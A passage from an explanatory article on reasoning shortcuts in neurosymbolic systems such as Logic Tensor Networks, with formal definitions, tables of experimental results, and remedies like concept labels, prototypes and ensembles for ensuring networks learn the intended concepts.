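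Adding the rule that no part of a bird is a muzzle would prevent the network from swapping "tail" and "muzzle" for all animals, because it would then label birds' tails as muzzles. But it could still swap the names for cats only. Whether training leads to that depends on how similarly the network represents cats' tails and birds' tails, which no rule specifies.

Donadello and colleagues' 2017 experiment largely avoided this problem because people had labelled the boxes, including tails and muzzles. Swapping the names "tail" and "muzzle" would have made all of those labels false and lowered the satisfaction of the knowledge base. The names in that system were therefore well supported by the labels, not by the rules.

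### Counting the shortcuts

These exchanges are reasoning shortcuts, meaning solutions that give the right answers and obey the rules although their concepts mean something other than intended. To define them formally, let $g$ be the true concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let $\alpha(g)$ be the concepts that the network outputs for such images. Let $\beta$ be the function that applies the rules to a set of concepts and returns an answer. Then $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut if the network can learn it, it differs from the truth for at least one $g$, and

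$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

The full definition also covers networks that divide their probability between several outputs. If the network gives one definite output for each $g$, the number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\bigl\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\bigr\} - 1$$

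Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains every $\alpha$ that the network can learn. The sum counts those that always lead to the right answer, and subtracting 1 leaves out the correct solution.

In the driving example, only one combination of concepts leads to "go", so the network has only one acceptable output for an empty road. Three combinations lead to "stop", so it has three acceptable outputs for each of the three situations where the car must stop. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. If ten combinations led to the same answer, that answer would multiply the count by $10^{10}$.

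The number of ways a network can satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts depends on the rules, the data, the training objective and the network's structure. Changing the rules can reduce this number if it breaks a symmetry between concepts. For example, a new rule could state that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If some pictures show a pedestrian at a green light, a network that mistakes the pedestrian for a red light would break this rule, because it would label the light both red and green.

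More varied data can also help. Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits is trained only on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut, because the first new sum fixes the value of 5 and the other sums then fix 4, 3 and 2.

The training objective can include a reconstruction penalty, which requires the network to redraw the image from its concepts. A network that labels both 2s and 5s as "4" can't redraw them reliably, because the label doesn't specify which digit to draw. But the penalty doesn't prevent exchanges, because a network that consistently labels 2s as "4" and 4s as "2" can redraw both.

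The structure of the network determines which solutions it can learn. If its "pedestrian" output could depend only on pedestrians and its "red light" output only on red lights, all 26 shortcuts would disappear. But building such a network requires knowing which parts of a picture show pedestrians, which is much of what the network was supposed to learn. Such a network is easier to build for digits that come in separate pictures.

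Choosing a different logical framework doesn't change the count, because fuzzy and probabilistic methods give the same results when all truth values are 0 or 1.

### How often networks take them

Marconato and colleagues measured shortcuts in LTNs and in two frameworks based on probability, DeepProbLog and the semantic loss. DeepProbLog computes the probability of an answer by adding the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. The semantic loss is a penalty that grows with the probability a network assigns to concept combinations that break the rules.

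In one task, the input was three bits, and the training label was whether their sum was odd. In the other, the input was two pictures of handwritten digits, and the label was their sum. Every possible combination occurred in the training data. The researchers trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. These are the shares of runs that had learned a shortcut:

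| Task | LTN | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two digits | 100% | 96.7% | 82.9% |
| Either task, with separate processing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first task, the network received the true bits as its input, so it only had to copy three numbers, not recognise anything. It still learned the wrong concepts in every run.

Separate processing means that the network handles each bit or digit on its own, for example by applying the same small network to each. This makes shortcuts impossible in both tasks. Two pictures of the same digit have a sum of twice that digit, which fixes its value. A network that flipped all three bits would turn every odd sum into an even one. (With two bits, flipping both wouldn't affect the answer, so one shortcut would remain.)

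Processing the digits separately wasn't enough to ensure that a network learned the concepts when the training data left out many combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd contains only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can therefore read even digits as odd ones and still get the sums right, for instance by reading a 4 and an 8 as a 3 and a 9.

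The next table shows the systems' F1 scores for identifying the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd, averaged over ten runs. All the systems used separate processing. The entropy term encourages a network to use all the concepts about equally often. The concept labels cover only some of the concepts.

| Added to training | LTN | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
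| Reconstruction | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Entropy | 53.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Concept labels | 0.2% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 38.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 0.2% | 1.9% | 61.5% |
| Entropy and concept labels | 98.6% | 88.0% | 41.5% |
| All three | 98.5% | 96.2% | 47.2% |

With nothing added, the LTN scored 98.1% on the sums but 0.3% on the digits. Random guessing would have scored about 10% on the digits. The LTN scored lower because it had learned a consistent set of wrong digit labels that still gave the right sums.

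No single addition was enough for any framework. Entropy and concept labels together worked very well for the LTN, but not for the semantic loss. Entropy alone raised the LTN's score on the digits to 53.9% but lowered its score on the sums to 81.9%.

Training on two tasks at once was more reliable. In another experiment with digits, the LTN scored 0.0% at identifying them when trained only on sums, 78.1% when trained only on products, and 98.3% when trained on both. The other two frameworks reached 99.8% when trained on both.

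The second task has to be chosen with care, though. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* is wrong to claim that the sums and products of two pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2), leave only the correct reading. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 gets the same sums and products. The training data would need another example to exclude this reading, such as a pair of 5s.

### Rules made true by avoiding their first half

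A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never asserting the "if" part. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, demonstrate this problem with a digit classifier that has no labelled 6s. Instead, it has the rule that if a picture shows a 9 when turned upside down, it shows a 6:

$$\mathrm{Nine}(R(x)) \to \mathrm{Six}(x)$$

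$R(x)$ is the picture $x$ after the turn. The rule is supposed to teach the network what a 6 looks like, but a network that never classifies a turned picture as a 9 satisfies the rule for every picture and learns nothing about 6s.

As with the rule about cats and tails, the product version of "if, then" favours this outcome. For example, if the network gives an unlabelled 6 a value of 0.6 for "the turned picture is a 9" and 0.05 for "the picture is a 6", the push to lower "9" is 0.95 and the push to raise "6" is 0.6. Labelled 9s counteract this, since an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9, but a flexible network may learn to tell the two apart by small differences.

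Takemura and Inoue propose writing the rules as a matrix in which each entry concerns one basic claim, such as "the first picture is a 2 and the second is a 3". Each claim corresponds directly to the network's outputs. Breaking a rule makes an extra claim, $z$, true, and training penalises this. If $a$ is the truth value of "9" and $c$ is that of "6", this encoding gives the rule about 6s

$$z = \max(0,\ a - c)$$

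In the example, $z$ is 0.55, and training lowers "9" and raises "6" equally strongly. This is better than 0.95 against 0.6, but a network that never answers "9" still gets a $z$ of 0. The shortcut still satisfies the logic, so any improvement comes from making the network less likely to learn it during training.

Takemura and Inoue report that their method significantly reduces both this problem and wrongly exchanged concepts, compared with earlier methods. For exchanged concepts, part of the benefit may come from how they wrote the rules. One of their tasks uses only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which leave three possible ways to read the digits. But their printed rule for a sum of 5 requires the network to read the first picture as a 2 and the second as a 3, which amounts to labelling both digits. A fair test of the matrix method would give an LTN the same rule.

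A simple safeguard is to report how often the "if" part of a rule is true on held-out images. If the network rarely classifies a rotated image as a 9, the rule's high truth value is no evidence that the network has learned to recognise 6s. The same problem inflated the answers to questions about zebras when most of the images showed something else.

### When the rules leave only one possibility

Some sets of rules don't allow concepts to be exchanged, and for these there is a much stronger argument that a predicate can represent the concept it is named after. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a problem of matching the network's outputs with concepts without breaking a rule. If the intended match is the only solution, there are no shortcuts.

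In the paper's first example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. The pairs that add up to 3 are 0 and 3, and 1 and 2. Either pair can go on the outside, and each pair can be in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 solutions. Labelling the second output "1" makes the third "2" and leaves only the order of 0 and 3 open, so two solutions remain (not four, as the paper states). One more label settles that order.

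Takemura and colleagues prove that if the intended match is the only solution, swapping two concepts never produces another valid one. The reverse is not true, so checking the concepts two at a time cannot establish that the intended match is the only solution. Suppose a network has to recognise hand signs for rock, paper and scissors and learns only from who wins. Swapping any two names would make some results wrong, but every result would still be right if the network called rock "paper", paper "scissors" and scissors "rock".

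Checking for shortcuts can therefore be slow. A single alternative solution proves that a shortcut exists and is easy to verify once found, but proving that there are no shortcuts requires excluding every alternative. The names of the 59 classes in the PASCAL-Part photographs, for instance, can be rearranged in about $10^{80}$ ways. A good program can exclude many alternatives at a time, but Takemura and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes them are also hard in general.

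They provide a program that checks whether the intended match is the only solution and another that adds constraints until it is. They also show that, in favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of solutions. If each label halved the possibilities, ten would be enough to choose among about a thousand.

Even when the rules have only one solution, a real network may not have found it. The guarantee in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and for LTNs it also requires suitable fuzzy operators. An LTN that satisfies its knowledge base to a degree of 0.9 doesn't fit perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

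### Labels, prototypes and uncertainty

The obvious remedy is to label some of the concepts. Marconato and colleagues tried this in 2023 with real driving scenes, where the network used 21 yes-or-no concepts to choose among four actions. They tested DeepProbLog because it was the only one of their three frameworks that guarantees that predictions satisfy the rules.

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
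|---|---|---|
| Actions and rules | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Actions and rules, with entropy | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| Actions and rules, with concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Concept labels only, with rules applied afterwards | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Concept labels made the network much better at predicting concepts and slightly worse at predicting actions. The last two rows show that training on the actions and rules as well as the concept labels raised the concept score by only 0.2 percentage points, so nearly everything the network learned about the concepts could have come from the labels.

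Even with labels, a flexible network might fit the labelled combinations of concepts and get the others wrong. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations.

Prototypes need far fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives each concept a prototype, as PROTO-LTN does for classes, but computes it by averaging the vectors of the concept's labelled examples. The closer an image's vector is to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept. An image without concept labels affects training through the rules and the final answer, as in an ordinary network, but here its effect also depends on how similar it is to the labelled examples.

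With one labelled example per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task with patterns of geometric shapes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts if the images of each concept form a separate cluster. This assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits but less so for pedestrians in traffic. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists the driving scenes as a case where neither prototypes nor concept labels removed every shortcut.

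Separate processing needs no concept labels and removed every shortcut in the tests with complete data, but a system has to locate the objects first. LTNs that work with bounding boxes already process objects separately to some extent, since a predicate such as Tail receives the numbers for one box at a time. The LTN then can't confuse one box with another, but it can still label tails as muzzles and muzzles as tails.

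If some shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which concepts are doubtful. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, to find different solutions. In the driving example, half of them might swap pedestrians and red lights. Given a picture of a pedestrian, the networks' average output would be 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "red light", while their outputs for green lights would all match. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that bears significantly improves how well systems indicate which concepts are unreliable. People can then label the doubtful concepts first, which takes fewer labels than the usual ways of choosing what to label.

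A single network can't represent this uncertainty correctly if it treats its concepts as independent, as many do. If it gave each concept a probability of 0.5, it would give "neither", and so "go", a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though every network in the group predicts that the car must stop. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids this with a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step. In tests, it matched or beat bears on how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and on how accurately it predicted concepts in unfamiliar kinds of data.

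Agreement among the networks isn't proof that they are right, however, since all of them may have learned the same shortcut.

### Testing a particular system

To find out whether a particular LTN has learned what a tail is, people should label tails and muzzles in photographs it hasn't seen and compare their labels with its outputs. A table of how often the LTN gives each name to each kind of part is more useful than a single accuracy figure, because it shows which concepts the LTN has confused. About ten labelled examples of each part would be enough to reveal that the LTN has completely swapped the two concepts. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 95% would take a few hundred.

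If the LTN has only swapped the names of tails and muzzles, it has still learned a useful distinction from the rules, and someone can rename the predicates. Renaming can't separate the two if the LTN has merged them into one concept.

High accuracy on photographs like those used in training doesn't show that the LTN learned the concept of a tail, because it may be relying on something that usually accompanies tails. Concept bottleneck models also showed that concept units can predict their concepts well while carrying unrelated information. People should therefore also test the LTN on ropes and tailless cats, as they would a unit named "tail". The equivalent test for the car would be to replace its rule with the ambulance's in a simulator and show it a pedestrian with no red light in sight.
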